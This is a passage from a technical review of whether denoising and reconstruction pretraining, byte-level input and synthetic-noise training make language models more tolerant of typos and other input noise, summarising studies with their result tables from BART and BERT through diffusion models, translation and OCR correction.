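(Precision is the share of the model's changes that were right, recall is the share of the needed changes that it made, and F0.5 combines them with more weight on precision.)

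The model trained only on reconstruction fixed as many errors as the one trained on real corrections, but about four in five of its changes were wrong. This is consistent with the formula for a model with the wrong q. Its training text had far more damage than learners' writing does, and damage of a different kind, since learners rarely replace a word with a random one. The loss function may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues computed it mainly on the damaged positions, plus 3% of the undamaged ones, so the model got little training in leaving correct words unchanged.

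The last row of the table shows that, after the same training on corrections, the model that had first learned to reconstruct text scored 5.4 points higher than the one that had not. Its knowledge of English carried over to real errors, and the corrected sentences taught it what mistakes learners make. The test measures grammar correction more than typo correction, because the researchers had already corrected simple misspellings during preprocessing.

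### Why researchers expected noise to help

BART is a denoising autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into an internal representation and then rebuilds the input from it. A network with enough capacity can do this by copying, which teaches it nothing. To prevent this, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues set a random share of the input values to zero and trained the network to rebuild the complete original (*Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, 2008). They reasoned that a good representation should hardly change when part of the input is missing, much as people can recognise a partly hidden object.

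Their experiments used images of handwritten digits. They trained the model to repair damaged images only to get a good starting point for a classifier, which they then trained on undamaged images.

An older result explains why noise might make a network more stable. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a network with outputs yₖ that receives numbers xᵢ as input. During training, a little random noise with mean zero and variance η² goes into each input. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the effect on the outputs, and the terms that are linear in the noise cancel on average. For the purpose of finding the best network, the expected squared error is then

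E + (η²/2) · average of Σₖ Σᵢ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²,

where E is the error without noise. The added term is large when a small change in an input causes a large change in an output. Training with noise therefore penalises steepness and favours a smooth function, whose output barely moves when the input moves a little.

Bishop's analysis doesn't apply to typos, because it depends on small changes to continuous inputs. A token is an entry in a list, and no token is 1% of the way from "from" to "form". The tokens of "doctro" may have vectors far from that of "doctor". The analysis would apply if one added small random numbers to the token vectors, but only to shifts of that size. Vincent and colleagues made a similar point about their own method, describing its corruption as "a large, non-additive, destruction of information" and saying that it trains a network to fill in blanks rather than merely to be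 smooth.

For text, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, found a closer equivalent. Suppose a simple model predicts each word from the word before it, using counts from a corpus. If a program replaces that earlier word with a random one with probability γ, choosing common words more often, the model ends up with

(1 − γ) · p(word | previous word) + γ · p(word).

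The prediction becomes a mixture of how often a word follows the previous word and how common it is overall. If "York" follows "New" 40% of the time and γ is 0.2, the model learns a probability of about 32%. It relies a little less on the previous word, which may be wrong. Replacing words with blanks also produces a mixture.

Xie and colleagues proved this for models based on counts, then tested the idea on neural networks. On a small corpus of about 930,000 words, replacing words with blanks lowered the perplexity of their medium-sized model from 80.4 to 78.8. Another scheme, which was more likely to replace a word if many different words could follow it, lowered it to 76.9. These are again scores on clean text, but the theory gives a modest reason to hope for gains on noisy text too, since a model that relies less on any single word should be less affected when one is damaged. The replacements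 were random, so they don't teach the model that "form" is a likely slip for "from".

### Fine-tuning on clean text

After pretraining, Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned BART on uncorrupted input, with no masks and with the sentences in their original order. For classification, both the encoder and the decoder receive the complete text, and a small classifier takes the decoder's final vector as input. For summarisation, the encoder receives the article and the decoder generates the summary.

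Vincent and colleagues used the same sequence for images, and it suits the aim of doing well on clean tasks. But neither stage trains BART on typos paired with their corrections. The web pages in its pretraining corpus contain some typos, but these also appear in the target text, so BART is trained to reproduce them. Any tolerance of misspellings would have to come from general knowledge of language and then survive fine-tuning on text that doesn't reinforce it.

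One experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how a team could fill the gap. To translate Romanian into English, they treated Romanian as a kind of corrupted English. They replaced the layer that converts BART's input tokens into vectors with a new encoder, trained to produce something that BART could restore to English. BART supplied the English, but the encoder had to learn the "noise" from pairs of translated sentences. With most of BART's own weights frozen, the system scored 36.3 BLEU, slightly below the 36.8 of a standard translation system. It reached 38.0 after they trained all the weights for a short time.

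### Reconstruction in current models

Diffusion models, which generate text by repairing it over several rounds, are now the main use of reconstruction objectives in new language models. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes three families with downloadable weights: LLaDA, with up to 100 billion parameters; NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, with up to 35 billion; and Google's Gemma Diffusion, with 26 billion. The main advantage of diffusion models is speed, because they can fill in many tokens at once. Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, produces more than 1,000 tokens per second. Nobody has yet trained a diffusion language model on the scale of the leading next-token models.

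LLaDA and Nemotron Diffusion are masked diffusion language models. To train one, a program picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, and masks each token with probability t. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from whatever remains visible on either side. The loss is

−E [ (1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x′) ],

where the sum covers only the masked positions and E is the average over documents, masking rates and choices of tokens. It resembles BERT's loss, but BERT masks a fixed 15% of the tokens. Because the rate varies all the way up to 1, a masked diffusion model can also write from nothing. It starts with a row of masks, fills them in, keeps some of its predictions and repeats the process with the rest.

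The factor 1/t offsets the number of masks. In a passage of 500 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about 50 tokens, each with a weight of 10, and a rate of 0.8 hides about 400, each with a weight of 1.25, so the total weight is about 500 in both cases. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) derives this weighting, which makes the loss an upper limit on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the text. *Trion-1* (2026) uses the same loss for a model of both language and proteins. *dQwen3.5* (2026) instead gives every masked token the same weight, so that more of the training goes to heavily masked text, which is what a model works from when it starts to generate text. With equal weights, the loss no longer provides that upper limit directly.

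The loss shares a limitation with BART's. Every visible token is correct during training, so the training includes no examples of revising one. Kuleshov and colleagues say this is why plain masked diffusion can't correct its own mistakes. One remedy is to re-mask some of the finished tokens and have the model predict them again.

For Gemma Diffusion, the program replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of masking them. The damage is unmarked, as it is with typos, so the model learns that any token may be wrong. But random replacement imitates typos poorly. Suppose the program replaces half of all tokens, drawing from a vocabulary of 100,000. The chance that "from" becomes "form" is then one in 200,000. Even if the context makes "from" 99% likely and "form" 1% likely, a perfect reconstructor that reads "form" would put the probability of "from" at only 0.1%. It would correct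 a word that made no sense in its place but leave a plausible near miss alone.

Kuleshov and colleagues use "error correction" to mean fixing mistakes that the model makes while generating. This process doesn't usually change the user's text. In the set-up that *dQwen3.5* describes, for example, the prompt stays fixed while the model fills in its response, so a "doctro" in the question is still misspelled after the last round.

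## Whether reconstruction pretraining makes a model tolerate real errors

Practice at repairing text may help a model cope with typos, but probability theory suggests it will help less than one might expect, because only the model's knowledge of the language, not of the training noise, carries over to new kinds of noise. If the practice does help, a model pretrained on reconstruction should lose less accuracy on noisy input than a comparable model pretrained another way. Lewis and colleagues ran no tests on typos when they introduced BART, so the evidence has to come from other models.

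### What a fair test must hold fixed

Ideally, someone would train two models that differ only in their objective and give both the same noisy text. Everything else that affects how a model handles typos would have to match:

- Training text. A model that has read more forum posts has seen more typos.
- Size. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a test with typos in up to 16 tokens of questions that each model had answered correctly. The larger models kept more of their accuracy.
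- Tokenizer. It determines whether a misspelled word breaks into pieces.
- Fine-tuning. Noisy examples at this stage can build a tolerance that pretraining did not provide.

The two models should also be about equally accurate on clean text, since a weak model can look robust when judged by its relative drop in accuracy. Each of the closest published comparisons leaves at least one of these factors uncontrolled.

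### BERT, T5 and GPT-2

In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) compared BERT, which was pretrained to fill in masked words, T5, which was pretrained to restore missing spans much as BART is, and GPT-2, which was pretrained to predict the next token. They altered the test inputs in eight ways, such as dropping nouns or changing 10% of the characters. GPT-2 was the most robust overall, followed by T5 and then BERT, whereas GPT-2 should have come last if reconstruction training helped.

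The table shows the relative degradation from changed characters on four of their tasks.

| Task | BERT | T5 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 42% | 43% | 48% |
| Paraphrase or not (MRPC) | 57% | 35% | 3% |

Only the paraphrase test shows a large gap between GPT-2 and BERT, and that gap may have little to do with understanding. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in the test are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 67%. GPT-2 scored 72% on clean text and about 70% on noisy text. BERT fell from 83% to about 36%, close to the score for always answering "not a paraphrase". Both models may have been mostly guessing on the noisy pairs, with GPT-2 happening to favour the more common answer.

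GPT-2 also started with a lower score. When Neerudu and colleagues had the models summarise news articles, changing characters in the articles lowered T5's score by 41%, from 0.34 to about 0.20, and GPT-2's by only 18%, from 0.21 to about 0.17. (The score is ROUGE-1, the overlap in words with a human summary.) T5 still did better on the noisy articles. The three models also differ in training text and tokenizer, and the researchers fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 themselves but downloaded a BERT that someone else had fine-tuned. These results don't support the claim that reconstruction helps, but they are only weak evidence against it.

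Pretraining a model to fill in masks doesn't by itself protect it from errors. *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?* (2023) reports results for BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all pretrained this way. On film reviews, where guessing gives about 50%, keyboard typos cut BERT's accuracy from 93% to 66%, RoBERTa's from 85% to 66% and ALBERT's from 92% to 67%. BERT lost much less accuracy when sorting news articles by topic, falling from 95% to 88%.

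Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, ran a better-controlled experiment because they started from the same BERT each time. They continued its masked-word pretraining for 9,500 steps on text with 5% synthetic misspellings, then fine-tuned it to pick out details such as cities and dates from users' requests. For the noisy test, they inserted real misspellings into 15% of the words.

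| Where BERT met misspellings in training | Flight requests (F1) | Other requests (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 86.5 | 91.2 |
| Continued pretraining | 86.8 | 91.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.6 | 95.3 |

The extra pretraining barely helped, while adding misspellings to the fine-tuning data recovered most of the lost performance. However, the pretraining target was the misspelled text itself, so the right answer for a masked "flite" was "flite". The experiment shows that 9,500 steps of exposure to misspellings achieve little, but it did not test the same amount of training with "flight" as the target.

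Wiemerslage, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Noise in Morphological Inflection*, found that pretraining on masked characters helped transformers learn word endings from faulty training pairs. The text that the finished models received did not have these faults, so the experiment does not show whether such pretraining helps a model tolerate errors in its input.

### Diffusion models under noise

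The largest models now trained on reconstruction are masked diffusion language models. In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tested whether they tolerate noise better than next-token models. They might, because a diffusion model uses the words on both sides of a typo. A next-token model reads from left to right, so it processes the typo before it has seen the words that follow, and any misreading may affect everything after it.

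The researchers compared two diffusion models with next-token models of about the same size. They paired LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. They used 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics and multiple-choice science.

They then damaged the questions with synthetic noise in 32 ways. Five kinds of noise affected characters: swaps, deletions, insertions, neighbouring keys, and look-alike letters from other alphabets. Each was applied at rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Four more kinds deleted words, shuffled them, repeated them, or replaced them with synonyms, each at 10%, 20% and 30%. Much of this is far worse than ordinary typing. In one of the paper's examples, a rate of 15% turns "What is the capital of France?" into "Wha tis hte cpaital of Farce?"

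| Task | Model | Clean | Noisy (average) | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | LLaDA | 18.5% | 12.8% | 31.9% |
| | Llama 3 | 54.5% | 32.3% | 40.8% |
| | Dream | 22.0% | 14.4% | 34.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | LLaDA | 62.5% | 43.4% | 30.6% |
| | Llama 3 | 46.0% | 24.5% | 47.0% |
| | Dream | 19.0% | 12.1% | 37.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 82.5% | 56.8% | 31.5% |
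| Science (ARC-Challenge) | LLaDA | 86.0% | 64.3% | 25.2% |
| | Llama 3 | 84.0% | 54.2% | 35.4% |
| | Dream | 81.5% | 64.9% | 20.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 90.0% | 72.0% | 20.0% |

LLaDA lost a smaller share of its accuracy than Llama 3 on every task, and did so in about nine out of ten noise conditions. Dream and Qwen2.5 were too close to separate on general knowledge and science, but Dream lost significantly more on mathematics. Yadav and colleagues conclude that tolerance depends on the model and its training, and that the diffusion objective does not guarantee it.

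The study's significance tests treat the 32 conditions as separate observations. They show that LLaDA's advantage is consistent across kinds of noise, but not that other diffusion models would have it. The study tested only one other diffusion model, which did not have the same advantage.

### Which pair is the fairer comparison

Dream and Qwen2.5 are much more alike than LLaDA and Llama 3. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dream 7B* that they started from the weights of Qwen2.5, kept its architecture, and trained it on another 580 billion tokens with the masked diffusion objective. Dream is therefore a next-token model with added reconstruction training, which brought no measurable tolerance of noise.

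This result is limited because Qwen2.5 had already seen 18 trillion tokens, so the reconstruction stage added only about 3% to its training text. Dream may have kept Qwen's strengths and weaknesses in handling typos. The two models' fine-tuning also differs, since only Qwen2.5 had reinforcement learning.

LLaDA learned by reconstruction from the start, so it is a stronger test of the objective, but comparing it with Llama 3 is less controlled. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports training LLaDA without reinforcement learning and on 2.3 trillion tokens, against 15 trillion for Llama 3. Yadav and colleagues describe its tokenizer as Llama 3's, but LLaDA's developers say they adapted a tokenizer to their own data. LLaDA's advantage could come from any of these differences.

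Nie and colleagues also trained a pair of one-billion-parameter models, one a diffusion model and the other a next-token model, with the same architecture, data and settings. They compared the two on six standard benchmarks to see how well diffusion scales. Running the same benchmarks with typos in the questions would be a much cleaner test of the training objective's effect than any of the comparisons above.

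At larger sizes, there is now a better match for Llama 3. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA on 12 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, it scored 14.5 points higher than LLaDA on a set of mathematics problems. Diffusion models have also grown much larger, for example in *LLaDA2.0* (2025), so results for LLaDA and Dream may not apply to the diffusion models people use now.

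### Weak baselines and damaged instructions

The mathematics results, which show the biggest gap between LLaDA and Llama 3, are also the least trustworthy. All four models scored lower on the clean problems than in the tests that Ye and colleagues report for the same benchmark:

| Model | Clean score in the noise study | Score in the Dream paper |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 62.5% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3 | 46.0% | 78.3% |
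| Dream | 19.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 82.5% | 91.6% |

Something in the noise study's set-up, perhaps the required answer format, evidently caused many wrong answers even without added typos. Yadav and colleagues attribute Dream's low general-knowledge score to gaps in its knowledge, but such gaps wouldn't explain why it failed four fifths of the mathematics problems.

The general-knowledge results have a different weakness. LLaDA lost a smaller share of its accuracy than Llama 3, but Llama 3 answered 32.3% of the noisy questions correctly, while LLaDA answered only 18.5% of the clean ones. LLaDA's advantage also varied with the kind of noise. When letters were swapped, as in "doctro", the two models degraded almost equally on general knowledge.

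The science results are the most reliable of the three, because all four models scored between 81% and 90% on clean questions. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, LLaDA's accuracy fell by 36% and Llama 3's by 51%, while Dream's fell by 29% and Qwen2.5's by 28%.

In the main experiment, the noise also damaged the instructions and the answer choices. Yadav and colleagues repeated part of it on LLaDA and Llama 3 with noise only in the question, using three kinds of noise at a rate of 20% and 100 questions per task. LLaDA still degraded less than Llama 3 on general knowledge (27.5% against 51.2%) and science (10.0% against 18.1%), but the gap almost disappeared on mathematics (48.8% against 52.7%). LLaDA's large advantage on mathematics in the main experiment may therefore have come partly from its ability to follow damaged instructions, although the smaller test also used a different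 mix of noise.

The study also gives teams a reason not to rely on a diffusion model's raw confidence to pick out messages that were too garbled to understand. On clean general-knowledge questions, LLaDA's average confidence, measured from the probabilities it gave to the words in its answers, was 99.9%, though it got fewer than one in five right. With 30% noise, the diffusion models' confidence stayed at 93% or more while their accuracy fell sharply, whereas the next-token models' confidence fell along with their accuracy.

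### Noticing an error and repairing it

LLaDA and Dream keep the prompt fixed and fill in only the answer, so they don't correct errors in the user's question. Their developers also masked only the response during fine-tuning.

Yadav and colleagues tested whether the models nevertheless detect the damage. They recorded the vectors inside each model at 17 layers and trained a simple classifier on them to tell damaged tokens from intact ones. At the best layer, the classifier was right 93.8% to 98.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures were very similar for the diffusion and next-token models. The researchers infer that the models detect the damage but fail to allow for it when they generate an answer, which they call a bottleneck at the decoding stage.

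The researchers acknowledge that this explanation rests on a correlation. A classifier may find information in a model's vectors that the model never uses. A stronger test would copy internal values from a run on the clean prompt into a run on the noisy one and check which values restore the right answer.

The classifier shows that the vectors encode whether a token is damaged, but not that they encode the word the writer meant. It could learn to flag "doct" followed by "ro" as an odd sequence even if the vectors held no trace of "doctor". The models might fail because they never identify the intended word, in which case the problem starts before decoding.

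The researchers then tried using the diffusion model as a corrector. They masked suspicious tokens in the prompt, had the model fill them in, and then asked for an answer. They reasoned that if the failure occurred during decoding, repairing the prompt should not help. The table shows some of the results for LLaDA on 200 mathematics problems with neighbouring-key typos at a rate of 15%.

| What the model re-predicted | Tokens changed per prompt | Accuracy |
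|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 49.5% |
| The two most suspicious tokens | 1.0 | 50.0% |
| Words flagged by a spell-checker | 9.0 | 42.5% |
| Tokens that the model gave a probability below 10% | 17.5 | 39.5% |
| Tokens that the model gave a probability below 50% | 23.0 | 28.5% |

The best version solved one more problem out of 200, and the others lowered accuracy. LLaDA's own probabilities were a poor guide to which tokens were wrong, since it often gave a corrupted token such as "teh" a probability near 1. The spell-checker flagged correct names and mathematical variables, and the model replaced them with invented ones. On general-knowledge questions, the largest gain was three out of 200.

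Yadav and colleagues take these failures as support for a decoding bottleneck, but a method that overwrites correct names and variables would fail wherever the bottleneck was. A perfectly repaired prompt is the same as the clean prompt, and on clean prompts LLaDA solved 62.5% of the problems, 13 points more than on the noisy ones. An accurate corrector would therefore help a great deal. The experiment shows only that LLaDA, used in this way, is a bad corrector, as one might expect of a model that was never trained to decide which visible tokens to distrust.

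### Bytes instead of tokens

Input units may matter more than the pretraining objective, since a typo can't break a word into unfamiliar tokens if the model reads bytes. Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) built ByT5, a byte-level version of mT5, the multilingual T5. Both models learned by restoring missing spans, so both should handle typos well if reconstruction were enough to make a model tolerant.

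The researchers fine-tuned versions of both models with 1.23 billion parameters on clean text to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then added noise that had not appeared in either model's training.

| Test text | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| 10% of characters missing | −18.3 points | −11.4 points |
| Some characters repeated | −12.3 | −5.9 |
| All capitals | −8.1 | −1.7 |
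| Random capitals | −19.2 | −5.9 |
| Capitals with a space after each letter | −34.4 | −24.4 |

ByT5 lost less than mT5 in every case. It scored slightly lower than mT5 on clean text but higher on all five kinds of noisy text, so its smaller losses aren't just due to a lower starting score.

The two models differ in more than their input. ByT5's encoder is three times as deep as its decoder, while mT5 divides its layers equally, and ByT5 was trained to fill longer gaps, of about 20 bytes. It was also trained on only about a quarter as much text, which should have put it at a disadvantage. mT5 uses 42% of its parameters for its vocabulary. ByT5 needs almost none, so Xue and colleagues used the freed parameters to make its layers larger.

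Working with bytes also helps a model that was never trained to reconstruct text. In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) trained BLT, an eight-billion-parameter model, to predict the next byte. They compared it with a next-token model built like Llama 3 and trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. They also tested Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16 times as much text. The models had to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage from four options.

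| Test text | Token model, same data | BLT | Llama 3.1, 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| 10% of characters missing | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| Some characters repeated | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Capitals separated by spaces | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| Average of the noisy scores | 56.9% | 65.1% | 64.3% |

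(The paper prints BLT's average as 64.3%, but the five scores above average 65.1%, which also fits the advantage of eight points that its text mentions.)

With the same training data, the byte model beat the token model by eight points on noisy text and by less than two on clean text. Llama 3.1 almost closed the gap, which suggests that a token model can learn to handle these kinds of noise if it is trained on enough text. Llama may have learned from the many oddly capitalised words on the web, without a training objective that supplied the correct spelling.

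The two experiments show that byte input helps under either objective, and that a model can learn to tolerate errors without reconstruction training. Neither experiment varies the objective while holding the input units fixed, so they can't show how much reconstruction would add.

These results also probably overstate the benefit of reading bytes for ordinary typos. Unusual capitals and spacing disrupt tokenization especially badly, because they change nearly every token while leaving the text easy for a person to read. Missing characters are closer to real typing errors, and the difference there was smaller, with the token model losing 25.3 points and BLT losing 22.4. Reading bytes should help even less with speech-recognition errors such as "won" for "one".

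Processing bytes instead of tokens makes a model slower, because a typical token covers about four bytes. On the sentence-pair task, ByT5 was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5, depending on model size, though it was about as fast on a single-word task. BLT avoids much of this slowdown by grouping bytes into patches and running the largest part of the model once per patch. It starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict, so it should use more computation on a surprising spelling than on a familiar one.

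BLT still writes its output one byte at a time, which is slow. In *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) give this as the main reason few developers have adopted byte-level models. They add a reconstruction objective to BLT's training, so the model learns to fill in blocks of masked bytes as well as to predict the next one. They estimate that this more than halves the data the hardware must fetch from memory during translation and code generation. As in LLaDA, the masks cover only the text the model is about to write, not the prompt.

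## Which noise to train on, and whether tolerance carries over to other noise

Sengupta and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy that BERT lost on misspelled requests by adding misspellings to its fine-tuning data. A team that does the same has to choose which errors to add, and its users will also make errors it didn't include. The team also has to choose the error rate, how much text to leave clean, and whether to add the errors once or generate new ones on every pass through the data. If the errors are added only once, the model sees the same misspellings on every pass and may memorise them. Generating new ones gives it a new version of each sentence each time.

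Most of the experiments below add noise while training a model for a task, usually translation, and not during pretraining. The two are closely related. Write x for the intended text, x′ for the noisy text and y for the correct translation. If the noise affects the translation only by hiding the intended text, the best possible model learns

p(y | x′) = Σₓ p(y | x) · p(x | x′).

The last factor is the distribution that a perfect reconstructor would learn, so learning to translate noisy text also teaches a model which corrections are likely. These experiments are therefore useful evidence about which kinds of noise a network can learn to handle and whether one kind prepares it for another. They don't show whether tolerance from pretraining would survive fine-tuning on clean text, or how much more a model would learn from pretraining, which uses far more text.

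### Training on one kind of noise

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained small translation models on TED talk transcripts, with 235,000 sentence pairs for French to English. The models built a vector for each word from its letters, so a typo couldn't split a word into odd tokens.

The researchers damaged the French text in several ways. One program scrambled all the letters of every word, turning "noise" into "iones". Another replaced one letter in every word with a neighbouring key, as in "noide". For natural errors, they collected corrections from Wikipedia's edit history and replaced words with their recorded misspellings wherever these existed, which changed about 40% of the words. They damaged each training set once and used it in place of the clean one.

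The table gives BLEU scores for French. The average covers six tests, including two milder kinds of scrambling.

| Training text | Clean | Scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 | 15.03 |
| Scrambled | 39.53 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 | 29.60 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 | 19.10 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 | 15.54 |
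| Scrambled and typos | 39.23 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 | 35.51 |
| All three | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 | 35.70 |

Each model did well on the kind of noise it was trained on and badly on the others. Training on scrambled words made the model worse at handling keyboard typos, with a score of 3.11 against 8.26 for the model trained without noise. Training on either kind of synthetic noise alone changed the score on natural errors by less than a point.

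Tolerance did carry over from severe scrambling to mild, but not from mild to severe. The model trained on fully scrambled words scored 39.46 on words with only two adjacent letters swapped. A model trained on such swaps scored 2.72 on fully scrambled words.

The researchers mixed the noises by picking one at random for each sentence. The three-way mixture had the best average, but only by a small margin, because half of the six tests involve scrambling. Its main advantage over the mixture of scrambling and typos was on natural errors, where it scored 31.77 against 18.71.

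### Why the tolerance was so narrow

The way the models read words may help explain this. Each one passes a word through 1,000 filters that span six letters. After training on scrambled words, the weights within a filter were nearly equal, so the filter responded to which letters were present and hardly at all to their order. That works for scrambled words, which keep all their letters, but a keyboard typo introduces a wrong letter. Belinkov and Bisk also built a model that averages the letters of a word, which discards their order. It scored 34.26 on French whether or not the words were scrambled, but 4.27 on keyboard typos.

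In a sample of about 40 natural German errors, 34% were phonetic spellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out letters, such as "Babysiter" for "Babysitter". None of the synthetic noise types reproduced either kind of error.

Training on natural errors also lowered scores on clean text the most, with the French score falling by about a third, from 42.54 to 28.77. This is probably because the program replaced a listed word every time it occurred, so the model hardly ever saw the correct spelling. Scrambling altered words just as consistently, but a model that ignores letter order can also process the clean word.

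The score of 36.00 on natural errors probably overstates the method's benefit, because the training and test errors came from the same list. The German list covers only 1,344 words, with two or three misspellings each. The German model trained on it scored 34.59 on natural errors, almost the same as the 34.79 that the clean model scored on clean text. The model may have memorized the list's roughly 3,400 misspellings, which would not help with new ones.

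Belinkov and Bisk also tested whether correcting the text could solve the problem. They ran the misspelled text through Google's spell-checker, accepted its first suggestion for every error it found, and translated the result with Google Translate.

| Language | Clean | Natural errors | After spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

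The spell-checker recovered about a third of the loss in German and less than a fifth in French, and it made the Czech translations slightly worse. Czech words have many inflected forms, and the checker often suggested many of them. Choosing the right one depends on grammar and context, and always accepting the first suggestion ignores both.

### A mixture that leaves most words clean

Two years later, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reported a more encouraging result from a similar experiment. It used the same TED talks and natural errors, but used the natural errors only for testing. In training, each word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance of each of four errors: losing a letter, gaining one, having one replaced at random, or having two neighbouring letters swapped. The program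 drew new noise on every pass through the training data.

| German words with natural errors | Trained on clean text | Trained on the mixture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |

At the highest error rate, training on the mixture recovered half of the BLEU points lost to natural errors in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. The loss on clean text was small and may be due to chance, since the French score rose by 0.33. At an error rate of 2.4%, however, the gain was too small to matter, so a team whose users make few mistakes has little to gain from this kind of training.

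Karpukhin and colleagues then trained German models on each type of noise alone, and on the mixture with one type removed. The scores are for the test with 39.4% errors, where the model trained on clean text scored 12.49 and the one trained on the full mixture scored 23.34.

| Noise | This noise alone | The mixture without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing letter | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Added letter | 15.00 | 18.81 |
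| Replaced letter | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swapped letters | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Missing letters mattered most by either measure. The researchers suggest that deletions and insertions shift the rest of the word, which forces the model to handle letters in unexpected positions. Missing letters were also common among the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined by hand.

Replaced letters did nothing on their own, yet taking them out of the mixture cost three points. Testing the kinds one by one would have led a team to drop a useful one. (The full mixture also damaged four times as many words as any single noise did, so some of its advantage may come from the higher rate.)

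The mixture did not help with Reddit posts, where scores went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other direction. The posts contain few misspellings. They are hard to translate because of new words, emoticons and shortened forms such as "catho" for "catholique", most of which the writers used deliberately. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports more success with noise that imitates social media, made by inserting typical features of such text by rule and by using back-translation to generate sentences in the same style. This recovered part of the lost accuracy.

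### Why the two translation studies disagree

Karpukhin and colleagues credit their better result to deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk did not use. This is probably the main reason, but the results also differ for swapped letters, which both groups trained on. Training on swaps lowered the German score on natural errors from 14.02 to 13.37 in Belinkov and Bisk's study, but raised it from 12.49 to 14.04 in the study by Karpukhin and colleagues.

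Belinkov and Bisk swapped letters in every word of four letters or more and reused the same damaged text. Karpukhin and colleagues swapped letters in a tenth of the words and drew new swaps each time. Either difference could explain the gap in results, as could the newer network in the later study, and a gap of this size could also be chance. Neither study varied only the noise rate or only whether the swaps were redrawn.

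Together, the results suggest that training on synthetic noise can recover part of the accuracy lost to natural errors if the noise resembles those errors and leaves most words intact.

### Copying the errors of a particular source

If resemblance matters, noise copied from the real source should work better than random noise. *NAT* (2020) describes how to produce such noise for scanned text. A program counts how often the recogniser makes each character substitution, then draws errors at those rates, so that "I" often becomes "1" and "$" becomes "5". Uniform noise would make every replacement equally likely.

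The best tests of this come from models that correct scanned text. *Leveraging Text Repetitions and Denoising Autoencoders in OCR Post-correction* (2019) took its error patterns from passages that appear more than once in a scanned collection, so no one had to correct a sample by hand. Models trained on this noise clearly beat those trained on uniform noise, and lowered the word error rate by nearly six percentage points from about 29%.

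Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026), in *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, found that training a corrector on the wrong noise can be worse than using no corrector. Uzbek official documents mix Cyrillic and Latin letters, and scanning software often picks a letter that looks right but belongs to the other alphabet. The researchers trained the same byte-level model twice, changing only the noise. The model trained on random visual noise raised the character error rate of real scans from 5.78% to 6.19%, while the one trained on look-alike letters lowered it from 5.78% to 4.91%.

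Their best system reached 3.69%, but they had also trained it on similar documents and limited how much of a line it could change. They took the proportions of its training errors from the test set, so the figure may be optimistic. A simple rule-based corrector in the same study restored 99.3% of the look-alike letters in synthetic text but only 7.2% of those in real scans, so testing it only on synthetic noise would have greatly overstated how well it works on real scans.

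### Errors that the training left out

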